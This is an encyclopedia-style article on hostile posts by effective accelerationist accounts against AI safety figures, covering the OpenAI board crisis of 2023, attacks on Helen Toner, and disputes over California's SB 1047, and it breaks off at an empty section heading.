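# Online pile-ons against AI safety figures by effective accelerationist accounts

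## Effective accelerationism, its opponents and what counts as a pile-on

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is a mostly online movement whose supporters want technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), to advance as fast as possible. It took shape in 2022 on Twitter, now X. The name plays on effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. EA has funded much of the work on AI safety, the field concerned with preventing severe harm from AI. Supporters of e/acc regard both EA and AI safety as obstacles, and much of what they post about them is mockery.

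Since 2023, the targets of hostile posts have included AI safety researchers, supporters of the California bill SB 1047, and the OpenAI directors with links to effective altruism who dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have put safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. The evidence is uneven on three separate questions: how much of the hostility came from e/acc accounts, whether anyone organised it, and how it affected the targets.

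### Origins and size

The earliest known trace of the movement is a May 2022 newsletter by four pseudonymous authors, who went by @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle on Twitter. Beff Jezos announced the idea on Twitter the same month and later admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately unserious provocation. *Tech Strikes Back* (2024), Nadia Asparouhova's sympathetic essay in The New Atlantis, traces the movement to the early pandemic, when a handful of people, many of them at large technology firms, talked late into the night on Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio rooms. They used pseudonyms so that they could complain without getting into trouble at work. Beff Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist and former Alphabet researcher whose name Forbes published against his will in December 2023. He now runs Extropic, a start-up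 that makes AI hardware.

The early Spaces drew fewer than ten people. By December 2023, The Free Press, an online news outlet, reported audiences of up to 10,000 a few times a week, and the movement had a flag, a merchandise shop and a logo designed by an OpenAI employee. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, both added "e/acc" to their profiles, and Tan invested in Verdon's company. Altman, who does not call himself e/acc, joked to Beff Jezos that "you cannot out-accelerate me". Kevin Roose recounted the exchange in a December 2023 New York Times column, which DT Next reprinted as *The Automation Race*.

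Some people adopted the label for reasons that had little to do with AI safety. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* says it should cover biotechnology, mind uploading, cryptocurrency and space, and praises its "radically libertarian slant".

Many outsiders take Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" for the movement's creed. Andreessen posted it on his firm's website on October 16, 2023. It argues mainly that a strong society needs growth, that technology is the only dependable source of growth, and that free markets develop technology better than planners do, because no planner can gather knowledge scattered among millions of people. One of its fifteen parts, "The Enemy", counts sustainability among the enemies, and another lists 56 "patron saints", including leading figures of e/acc. Four months earlier, in "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen had accused critics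 of unregulated AI of spreading a moral panic and had described believers in regulation against existential risk as part of a cult. So before the OpenAI crisis, talk of cults and enemies was already coming from a billionaire writing under his own name as well as from anonymous accounts.

The movement's size in 2026 is hard to estimate because it has no membership to count. *the slow death of the accelerationist*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, places the peak in the summer of 2024 and says e/acc is now mostly dead, with little or no mention of it on Twitter. This is one writer's impression, and the post gives no figures. A commenter suggests that e/acc faded because its supporters largely got what they wanted, a technology sector free to build without regulation. The same commenter describes the movement as "politically shackled to MAGA", which would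 be a change, since Asparouhova had found an informal Twitter poll in which e/acc supporters split about evenly between left and right.

In November 2026, Verdon signed the "MisAnthropic Statement", an open letter against the AI company Anthropic, alongside Émile Torres, one of the sharpest critics of accelerationism. *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) still describes Verdon as the leader of the "all-gas, no-brakes" view of AI.

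Many people outside e/acc now use its vocabulary, so the word "doomer" in a 2026 post is poor evidence that its author belongs to the movement. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets that attacked AI safety and its advocates, and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including the charge that effective altruism is a "doomer cult". Many of the most vocal accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or political groups working on the industry's behalf. Because Johnston searched for hostile posts, the collection cannot show what share of all talk about AI was hostile.

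### Why AI safety became the adversary

Verdon and Bayeslord gave their reasons in July 2022, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They begin with the physicist Jeremy England's work on the origin of life, from which they conclude that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more free energy and turn it into entropy. Life is one such arrangement. Intelligence, they continue, is the same adaptation on a shorter timescale, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that belongs to a whole civilisation. Then they bring in Fisher's theorem of natural selection, in their version:

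rate of change of average fitness ∝ variance in fitness

The founders compare companies, states and technologies to evolving organisms, and argue that regulation slows their improvement by reducing the variation among them. They also argue that regulators' interventions misfire because regulators rely on crude models of a chaotic system they can only partly observe. They conclude that the market should find the uses of each new technology, and contrast this view with that of the "anti-AGI factions of EA" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can).

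The argument doesn't show that people ought to want what nature favours. One reader made this point beneath the post with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the ecosystem. A second problem matters more for AI. Variation and selection improve a population only if it survives its failures, and the failure that AI safety researchers worry about would kill everyone. The founders reply that higher forms of intelligence will win out over "zombie" forms because evolution favours them, but this is reassuring only to someone who already trusts evolution to pick what is good.

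Whether or not it is sound, this kind of argument leaves little room for honest disagreement. If acceleration is the will of the universe and nobody can stop it, a person who asks for a pause is holding back life itself, not just weighing a risk differently.

Effective accelerationists found their targets after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on the most powerful models for at least six months, and in May the heads of the leading laboratories signed a statement on the "risk of extinction from AI". President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety in October, and by December the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was saying publicly that the country could not embrace "effective acceleration" with AI. Governments now took seriously what had been a niche concern. Asparouhova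 thinks the accelerationists objected most to technologists fretting about their own work. Verdon has said much the same, describing e/acc as an ideology "where the engineers and builders are heroes".

Supporters of e/acc see it as the weaker side in this quarrel. The Free Press reported that their EA rivals dominated policy discussions in Washington, and quoted the technology founder Antonio García Martínez as saying that the biggest firms use AI safety as an excuse to keep start-ups from competing. Jokes are quick and inexpensive to use against an opponent with money, institutes and access. The investor Joe Lonsdale presents e/acc as a "cultural counterforce" to "degrowth and doomer movements" and notes that it grew popular through viral memes. Roose wrote that when officials began to warn about the movement, the e/acc crowd took it as a sign that "they had trolled the right people".

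The complaint about money and influence has some merit. Johnston, a critic of the backlash, grants that many well-funded groups are trying to draw public attention to AI risk. People with no sympathy for e/acc have made similar charges. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) report in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that researchers who work on present harms such as bias see the camp worried about extinction as better organised and better at getting sympathetic people into influential positions, although that camp disputes the imbalance. Still, the underdog label fit e/acc far better in 2022, when it was a few anonymous engineers, than it does now that its supporters include Andreessen and Tan.

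The founders also deny that they oppose alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Bayeslord asked never again to see a tweet claiming that they did, called "reliability engineering" valuable, and added, "we also want the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose." In March 2023, both founders debated the issue with Nathan Labenz, an AI commentator, on an episode of the podcast Moment of Zen, *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023). Their stated objection is therefore to particular people and the power those people might gain, and this has not changed. A chapter of Verdon's podcast interview with Hsu, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, is titled "Doomers Power Centralization", and Dellinger reports that Verdon objects to Anthropic because it might lock its competitors into safety requirements.

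Some opponents believe e/acc supporters would accept human extinction, because the July 2022 text says e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *based beff jezos and the accelerationists*, calls this a smear, since Verdon has said that a world with less consciousness would be worse. The commenter thinks the real disagreement is over whether to trust markets to keep AI aligned. The founders' statements are much better evidence of what the founders profess than of how thousands of people under the same label behave.

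### What "doomer" and "decel" imply

Studio Dirt defined a "doomer" as someone who thinks AI will bring humanity to a tragic end. "Decel" is short for "decelerationist". "Safetycel" combines "safety" with the ending of "incel", an insult for sexually frustrated men.

Each of these words can describe a real opinion. Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who gives thousands of dollars a year to AI safety work, told The Free Press that he thinks AI "is going to kill us", and "doomer" is a fair if unfriendly summary of that forecast. But the word also suggests a gloomy temperament, which lets people treat an estimate of risk as a mood and ignore the reasons for it. "Decel", in its narrow sense, fits anyone who wants AI development to slow down. E/acc supporters also use it more widely, for someone passive and fond of bureaucracy. The New Atlantis article's best example is the comfortable employee of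 a large technology company, who may never have thought about extinction. This wider sense is wrong for somebody like Shapira, who starts companies.

Labels of this kind affect a debate even when nobody means them cruelly. Writing about the split between AI ethics and AI safety, Bristow and colleagues draw on research into political conflict to argue that sorting opinions into exclusive camps makes people easier to stereotype and hides those whose views span both. Their argument also applies to a researcher who wants strict tests for the largest models but is enthusiastic about nearly every other technology.

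### From criticism to coordination

Suppose a fictional researcher, Anna Brandt, posts that companies should have to test their largest AI models before release. One account replies that compulsory testing would burden small companies more than large ones, and that Brandt has offered no evidence that it works. This is *criticism* because it addresses what she wrote, even if it is rude or mistaken. A second account pastes her face onto a street preacher holding a sign about the end of the world. This is *mockery*, which makes her look ridiculous without answering her argument.

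Then an account with 300,000 followers quotes her post and adds a laughing face. By evening, 800 people, most of whom had never heard of her, have sent hostile replies. Brandt is now the target of a *pile-on*, in which many accounts direct hostile posts at one person within a short time, whether or not anyone planned it. The large account's quote is an example of *amplification*, which is reposting or quoting that shows a post to a much bigger audience.

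For the next two weeks, thirty of those accounts reply to everything Brandt writes, and one tells her that she deserves to be hurt. *Harassment* is hostile conduct towards a person that is repeated or severe. All thirty accounts meet this definition because their conduct is repeated, and the one that says she deserves to be hurt also meets it because that remark is severe. The other 770 accounts do not meet it. Someone then publishes her home address. This is *doxxing*, which means publishing a person's private details, or the identity behind a pseudonym, against that person's will.

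Finally, a member of a private chat group leaks messages in which six of the accounts choose Brandt as a target and agree on a time and a joke. The messages are the first proof of *coordination*, which means that accounts act on a shared plan instead of reacting separately to the same post, and they prove it only for those six. Coordination comes last in the story because evidence of it tends to surface late, if at all. It is not the most serious item in the series, since a death threat from a stranger acting alone is worse than a harmless joke planned among friends.

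The evening of the 800 replies is hard to classify. If each reply was one person's mild joke, nobody did much individually, but Brandt still had 800 of them to read. Calling it harassment would blame each person for what only the crowd did, and calling it ordinary criticism would ignore what it is like to receive them all. The term "pile-on" is useful here because it describes the crowd and leaves open whether any member of it did something wrong.

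### Questions for judging an episode

Hostile posts take roughly six forms: ridicule, group labels, accusations about motives, calls to exclude someone from a job, board or debate, exposure of private details, and threats. A single serious instance of either of the last two is harassment. Accusations about motives need the most care because some are true. It may be a matter of record, and fair to raise, that an EA funder pays a researcher's salary, but the claim that the researcher is lying about the danger for the sake of that salary needs separate evidence.

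For any particular episode, six things are worth establishing.

- Who began it? The first hostile post and the post that made it spread are often by different people, and the earliest surviving post may not be the earliest one, since users delete things.
- Which accounts identified as e/acc? An account counts if it carries the label or declares support for the movement; opposing AI regulation is not enough. Writers have been loose about this. The Free Press passed on the word of one unnamed source that almost all of the 770 OpenAI employees who threatened to quit over Altman's dismissal were "of the e/acc mindset", but wanting one's chief executive back is not membership of anything. Profiles also change, so a dated copy is better evidence than a recollection.
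- How far did it spread? Views, reposts and the number of separate authors measure different things. One cruel joke with a million views is not a million people being cruel.
- What form did it take, out of the six above? A single episode usually mixes several, and a threat from one account says nothing about the others.
- What suggests coordination? Leaked plans or an open call to target somebody are strong evidence. Similar wording and a sudden burst of posts are weak evidence by themselves, because a shocking piece of news or one popular account can produce both, which is why researchers turn to statistical tests.
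- What did the target do? People answer back, block accounts, lock their profiles, leave a post, or carry on as before. Someone who falls silent after a pile-on may have done so out of fear, but may also have changed jobs, taken legal advice or lost interest in Twitter, and the target's own account, ideally from the time, is usually the only way to tell.

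## Posts and press reports from the OpenAI board crisis

In November 2023 the quarrel between accelerationists and effective altruists reached OpenAI's board. The company was controlled by a non-profit board whose duty was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not to serve investors. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* lists six directors at the time. Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. McCauley and Toner had both worked in the effective altruism movement.

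On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman, saying in a short statement that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned. By the following Wednesday, OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had lost their board seats.

### The weekend's posts

The directors had given almost no reasons for firing Altman, so other people supplied their own. *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report from the Saturday morning, quoted Brockman's statement that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened by what the board did". The same morning, an OpenAI executive told staff that the decision resulted from a breakdown in communication, not from malfeasance or the company's safety practices. Many people on Twitter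 had already decided that effective altruists were behind the firing.

Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, collected several of the posts for Fortune on the Sunday afternoon. Matt Parlmer, who runs the Michigan company General Fabrication, called the firing a "ridiculous stunt" and told "doomer people" that "everybody is ready to bounce you out of polite sane person company". Beff Jezos, whose real name was not yet public, replied that this had always been their plan: "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." He predicted that nobody would trust EAs and doomers again, and advised readers to make sure their own boards were "e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined". Andreessen posted "E/acc!" on the Saturday afternoon, and that weekend he also reposted a thread that led back to Parlmer.

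Two of these three men count as e/acc, since Beff Jezos co-founded the movement and Andreessen was using its name as a slogan. The word "doomer" doesn't show whether Parlmer was a supporter. None of the three named a director in the posts that Lichtenberg quotes. They attacked a group, with a label, an accusation about its motives and a call to shut its members out. The thread was not a pile-on, because a pile-on targets a particular person, but an AI safety researcher in San Francisco who read that "everybody" was ready to shun such people might still have felt targeted.

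Andreessen's role was amplification, but its extent is unclear because Lichtenberg gives no view counts. The closest thing in the thread to a shared plan is the advice that founders choose certain directors. Founders often pick like-minded directors, and the advice did not call for anyone to go after Toner or McCauley.

Press reports don't show how many accounts joined in. Lichtenberg thought the sentiment was widespread in Silicon Valley and compared the mood with the panic over Silicon Valley Bank's failure earlier that year. The Peak, a business newsletter, offered to explain why e/acc accounts on X were "so riled up". The following year a LessWrong user asked, in a post titled *What evidence is there for (or against) theories about the extent*, how far EA interests had motivated the firing, and recalled that some e/acc supporters had commonly held EA solely responsible. These three impressions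 are consistent, and they establish that e/acc accounts took part, but not what share of the anger was theirs.

### The infiltration charge

A weaker version of Beff Jezos's allegation is true. Two of the six directors had EA ties, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of EA causes, had given OpenAI $30 million. Toner had also clashed with Altman over AI safety. In October 2023, she and her co-authors published a paper that portrayed the approach of Anthropic, a competitor, more favorably than OpenAI's. The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*, relying on The New York Times, reports that Altman reprimanded her for the paper and tried to remove her from the board in the weeks before his dismissal.

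Infiltration, though, means getting in under false pretences in order to take over. Toner had sat on the board since 2021, and her connections to EA were not hard to find. The closest thing to concealment came from an OpenAI spokesman, who told the news site VentureBeat shortly before or during the crisis that "none of our board members are effective altruists". According to a second article in The Daily Beast, others quickly debunked this claim. Readers might reasonably have wondered what OpenAI was hiding, but the directors had not issued the denial.

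A bigger problem for the theory is that Toner and McCauley had only two of the six votes and could do nothing without Sutskever and D'Angelo. The Daily Beast article got around this by claiming that all the remaining directors had "tacit and explicit links" to EA. D'Angelo had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, EA's best-known donor, and sat on the board of Moskovitz's company Asana. These connections are poor evidence of what he believed, and the theory also has to account for Sutskever's vote.

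Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, became OpenAI's interim chief executive on the Sunday night. He wrote that he had checked the board's reasons for removing Altman before accepting the job, and that the directors had not acted over any specific disagreement on safety. Shear was hardly neutral, since the board had just hired him. But he also said he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models, and that support would be odd if the directors secretly wanted to slow AI development.

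Later reporting described some of the directors' complaints about Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter. By this account, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee run jointly by OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Any director could object to that, whatever her philosophy. But Altman had allegedly misreported a safety review, and someone who worries about catastrophe from AI will care more than most whether the review took place. Toner's EA convictions may well have affected how seriously she took the lapse, but that does not amount to a plan to subvert the company.

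The directors did little to defend themselves, offering the phrase "not consistently candid" and then saying almost nothing in public while most people were making up their minds. Some effective altruists were angry about this too. A few argued online that the two women should explain themselves or step down, and one begged anyone who knew them to ask them to reconsider.

### Investors and employees

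Several of the loudest critics had reasons that did not depend on effective accelerationism. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and ally of Elon Musk, wanted Altman reinstated, the board filled with founders and investors "who have skin in the game", the non-profit converted into an ordinary corporation, and shares for Musk in return for the first $40 million or more. These proposals were about who should own the company, but Lichtenberg took Sacks to be speaking for a Silicon Valley tired of doomers.

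Vinod Khosla's firm was among the first to invest in OpenAI's for-profit arm, in 2019, and Semafor reported on November 21 that he and the other investors now held shares of uncertain value. Less than a week before the firing, he had told a conference, on the subject of corporate structure, "If you're talking about changing the world, who freaking cares?" Khosla Ventures' *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence* gives the opening of his op-ed for The Information, in which he wrote that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism, misapplied, could have delayed free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. The tone is similar to that of Beff Jezos's reply, but Khosla wrote as the company's first venture investor and said so in his opening sentence.

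OpenAI's staff were harsher about the directors than Khosla was. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes them as saying they were unable to work with "people that lack competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". The employees who signed the letter under their own names had seen the board up close, and they were criticizing how the directors did their job.

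Employees also had their own fears. According to Windows Central, Toner later said they rallied to Altman because they had heard the company would fail without him, and because some who did not particularly want him back feared retaliation once his return looked certain. Toner had an interest in believing that support for him was weaker than it seemed. Even so, employees' worries about their jobs, their shares and their returning boss explain hundreds of signatures better than the "e/acc mindset" that an unnamed source suggested to The Free Press.

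### What removed the directors

The Scientific American opinion piece *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* called the outcome "a resounding victory" for effective accelerationists. They got the result they wanted, but the order of events makes it doubtful that they did much to bring it about.

The pressure on Toner began with Altman's attempt to remove her, before anyone posted anything. According to The Wall Street Journal's sources, OpenAI executives were also complaining on a Slack channel two days before the firing that the press might paint the company as "a bunch of effective altruists". Sutskever was in the channel. So people at the top of the company wanted to be rid of the EA connection before Beff Jezos had any news to react to.

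The weekend that followed is the closest the episode comes to a test. From Friday to Sunday the directors faced both the hostile posts and pressure from OpenAI's leadership, which had asked them to resign and, in the words of the employees' letter, "worked with you around the clock" to find a way out. The directors refused to resign. On Sunday night all four reaffirmed their decision in a signed memo, and they brought in Shear.

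On Monday, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. The journalist Max Read's *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama* places Sutskever's public apology for his part in the firing about five hours later, around the same time as the employees' letter. The signatories said they might resign and follow Altman to Microsoft. Tech Monitor (2023) reported that 505 of 700 employees (72 per cent) had signed, including Sutskever and Mira Murati, the technology chief who had served as interim chief executive over the weekend. Read writes that the share had reached 90 per cent by the afternoon.

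The threatened staff walkout put more pressure on the board than rude posts did. The directors could not run the company without the nine in ten employees who were threatening to leave, and those employees had other jobs to go to. Sutskever also no longer supported the decision, which left three directors to defend it. On Tuesday, Altman, the directors and Shear began negotiations, which ended with a new board of former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor, economist Lawrence Summers, and D'Angelo.

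Online hostility could still have had an indirect effect. It might have put pressure on Sutskever as he changed his mind, or shown undecided employees that the industry was on Altman's side, but there is no evidence for either. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises Hagey's simpler explanation, that the directors failed to persuade the executives and employees. The Scientific American piece talks of an e/acc victory, but it blames "extremely rich people who didn't like its personnel decisions". Microsoft's offer and the letter would still have existed without the posts.

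### What people aimed at Toner and McCauley

In *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Fortune, December 7, 2023), Robison wrote that Toner had swiftly acquired a "less-than-flattering rap online" for her part in the firing. This is evidence from the time that people were hostile to Toner herself and not only to EAs in general. Robison quotes none of the posts and does not say whether e/acc accounts wrote them.

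Khosla's op-ed mocks Toner's job title without naming her. He offered "Director of Strategy at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology" as an example of the fancy titles that can give people "a false sense of understanding" of how start-ups work. The mockery implies that policy researchers make poor directors of young companies, but that argument fits this board badly. D'Angelo ran a technology company and McCauley was an entrepreneur, and both had reached the same decision as Toner.

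In *I love you all (except for you)*, the Australian newsletter Capital Brief presented the crisis as EA against e/acc, with Toner, an Australian, at the centre, and thanked another outlet for finding out which school she had attended. This was local curiosity and nothing like doxxing. McCauley attracted less notice, some of it for her marriage to an actor. Read, a commentator with no connection to e/acc, posed as a baffled newcomer to the story and asked what "Joseph Gordon-Levitt's wife" had to do with it. He was making fun of how confusing the news was, but the joke reduced an OpenAI director to somebody's wife.

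None of these reports mentions a threat against either woman, a sexist slur, or the exposure of an address or other private details, whether by e/acc accounts or anyone else online. Women in public roles often get such abuse in replies and private messages, where a business reporter is unlikely to see it, so its absence from the coverage is only weak evidence that it did not happen.

Some people saw sexism in the result. Tangermann, in *Diversity Fire*, pointed out that Altman's return left no women on the board. Both women who had voted against Altman left the board, while D'Angelo, who had voted the same way, stayed. But Sutskever also left, and the two women were the two directors with a background in effective altruism, which executives had been complaining about on Slack. Four people are too few to show whether the outcome reflected a dislike of women, a dislike of EA, or the ordinary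 bargaining that ends a boardroom fight.

The unflattering picture of the directors also spread well beyond social media. Six months later, Fortune (2024) wrote that the lack of reasons had made Altman seem "wronged by a bunch of clumsy amateurs for no good reason". Someone who disliked Toner in December 2023 could as easily have got that view from a newspaper as from Beff Jezos.

### Toner's replies and the thread of May 2024

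Toner answered the main accusation on X as soon as she had stepped down, writing that the decision concerned the board's ability to supervise the company and that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". In December she told The Wall Street Journal, in the interview that Robison reports, that the aim had been to strengthen OpenAI and that the problem was a lack of trust, not AI safety.

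In the same interview, Toner accused the company of an "intimidation tactic". She said an OpenAI lawyer had told her that the firing might bring the company down and that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign immediately. This was the only act of intimidation she described, and it came privately from inside OpenAI, not from an online mob.

Toner and McCauley returned to the subject in May 2024 with an article in The Economist. They argued from their own experience that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and that AI companies therefore should not regulate themselves. Two days later, on May 28, The TED AI Show released a podcast interview with Toner. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports her charges that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, had in some cases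 lied to it outright, and had lied to other directors after her paper came out to push her off the board. She also said the board learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. Tong's Reuters report, *Ex-OpenAI board member provides her first detailed account of CEO ouster*, adds her statement that two executives had complained of "psychological abuse" and had sent screenshots.

The podcast set off a second round of attacks. An anonymous account posted a thread on X against Toner that drew about 200,000 views, and Taylor and Summers replied to her in The Economist on behalf of the new board. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, challenged both in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*. He thought the thread was "wrong on every point", and readers can check that judgment against his summary of it.

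The thread's first point was that a model underlying ChatGPT had already been available to the public, so the board could hardly have been surprised. Marcus replied, correctly, that the earlier product was a tool for programmers, while ChatGPT was a consumer service that went viral. The thread does not contradict Toner's statement that nobody told the board in advance. At most, it suggests that the omission was less serious than she made it sound.

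The author also wrote that they had never heard Altman claim to have no financial interest in OpenAI. Marcus could easily answer this, because Altman had told the US Senate under oath, "I have no equity in OpenAI." Toner made the more specific complaint that Altman had presented himself to the board as having no financial interest without mentioning that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, the company's investment vehicle.

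The last and gravest accusation was that Toner herself was guilty of "outright lying". On the podcast she said that the directors had not wanted the company to fall apart, but in November 2023 she had told executives that its destruction could be consistent with the board's mission. Futurism, retelling The New York Times, gives a stronger version, in which she thought destruction more consistent with the mission than Altman's return. Her statements are in tension, and this is the best of the thread's three points. Marcus answers that on the podcast she was describing what the board preferred, and to the executives what it was prepared to accept. The directors eventually gave up their seats and let Altman return when the alternative was collapse, which is hard to explain if they had wanted the company gone. The tension between her two remarks does not show that she said something she knew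 to be false, as the charge of lying requires.

Marcus goes too far in the other direction when he says that the post "was not in good faith". He shows that it was mistaken, but he says nothing about who wrote it or why. He also does not call the author an e/acc supporter, so the thread does not belong on the list of e/acc attacks. It was one person's argument about what Toner had said, and it included an unfair accusation. The replies might change that verdict, but Marcus does not describe them. The post *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* covers the same interview claim by claim and is a fair example of how to doubt Toner's story at length without abusing her.

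Marcus was more worried by Taylor and Summers, whose names and positions gave their article more weight than any anonymous account could have. They disputed that a safety emergency had led to the firing, but Marcus points out that the old board had never claimed one and had complained instead about a lack of candour. He also notes that a summary on OpenAI's website of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust. This supports Toner on the reason for the dismissal, though it leaves open who was to blame for the breakdown.

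By then, opinion in the press was shifting in Toner's favor. Fortune wrote that week that Altman's reputation was "taking a real battering", and Hetzner set her account beside complaints from Jan Leike, who had just quit as joint head of an OpenAI safety team, and the actress Scarlett Johansson. Toner has continued to speak and write publicly. Nathan Labenz, who had debated the founders of e/acc in March 2023, later interviewed her for The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*. He introduced her as the author of a new newsletter who was still best known to the general public for temporarily firing Sam Altman.

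## Published attacks on supporters of California's SB 1047

In 2024, the dispute over AI safety moved from OpenAI's boardroom to the California legislature, where Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. Many opponents attacked the bill and its supporters under their own names, in open letters, newsletters and articles, so it is easier than in the OpenAI case to tell who made an accusation and whether it was true. Much of what they wrote was ordinary argument about the bill, but some of it was false, and some of it attacked particular people.

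### What the bill required

Wiener released an outline in September 2023 and introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. The final version applied to models that took more than $100 million of computing power to train, and to versions of them that cost more than $10 million to modify. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as mass casualties from a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did over $500 million of damage. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that each developer would write its own safety plan, publish a redacted copy, hire an outside auditor every year, and be able to shut down any copy of the model under its control. The bill would also protect whistleblowers and set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for start-ups and academics.

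Three organisations sponsored SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, and Encode Justice is a youth movement for AI regulation. The third, Economic Security Project Action, is a progressive non-profit. It came up with the idea of CalCompute, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account of the fight relies on anonymous supporters of the bill.

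The state Senate passed SB 1047 on May 21 by 32 votes to 1. In June, Wiener added the $100 million minimum. In August, amendments removed a penalty of perjury, replaced a planned regulator called the Frontier Model Division with a smaller board, and stopped the attorney general from suing a developer unless a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. The Assembly passed this version on August 28 and the Senate on August 29 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The following year he signed a related bill by Wiener, SB 53.

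### Objections to the text

*California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024), published by Fortune in July, reported the views of three critics. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, thought lawmakers should regulate harmful uses of AI, such as deepfake pornography made without consent, and leave the underlying models alone. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models, agreed with the aim of making developers accountable but pointed out that public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers train models too. Daniel Jeffries, who runs an AI start-up, feared that a small unelected board would enforce vague standards and could change them overnight.

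Open-source AI was the most common worry. Anyone can download an open model and modify it, and the original developer can't control what they do with it. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* argued that holding developers liable under these conditions amounted to gradually phasing out open-source AI near the frontier. Brookings defends the bill but accepts part of this argument, since a jury might well find that a company failed to take reasonable care if it released a dangerous model without restrictions. It also concedes that the May version was flawed because it let one developer keep altering another's model indefinitely without taking over the liability.

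A group of Democrats in Congress led by Zoe Lofgren also objected. In an August 15 letter quoted by Roll Call, they wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill neglected existing harms such as disinformation. Even Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in June that such regulation was too early. Anthropic then proposed amendments, Wiener accepted many of them, and in August Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

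The $100 million minimum addresses much of Jernite's objection, because few coalitions of researchers can spend that much on a model. The worry about open source is harder to dismiss. Many people made these arguments without thinking badly of Wiener or the sponsors.

### Claims that misdescribed the bill

Opponents also criticised provisions that the bill did not contain. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) said developers would have to prove that nobody could use their models for certain hazardous purposes. Lovely points out in *Lies and deception* that the text at the time required only "reasonable assurance" and expressly ruled out any demand for full certainty. Others warned that the bill would crush small start-ups, which had no duties under it. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted the amount of "misconception" about SB 1047 and said its requirements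 "are not onerous".

The argument over the bill's shutdown requirement, or "kill switch," was less one-sided. The Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune that it would devastate open-source AI, because developers cannot switch off a model that other people have downloaded. Lovely calls this false. Wiener said in July that a recent amendment had made it "crystal clear" that the requirement did not apply once a model had left its developer's possession. But Brookings found the June 20 wording ambiguous, so Li's reading was possible even though it was not what Wiener intended. One phrase limited the duty to copies that the developer controlled, while another applied it to "a covered model" without that limit. Legislators fixed the second phrase only in the final amendments, after Li's article was published.

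*Things I Learned Making the SB 1047 Documentary*, a LessWrong post by a film-maker, traces some of the talking points from a16z's early lobbying to Li, then to members of Congress, and finally to Nancy Pelosi's statement opposing the bill. This establishes the order in which people used the arguments, but not that Li took hers from a16z, although the firm had invested in her start-up, or that she didn't believe them.

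### How the jail claim spread

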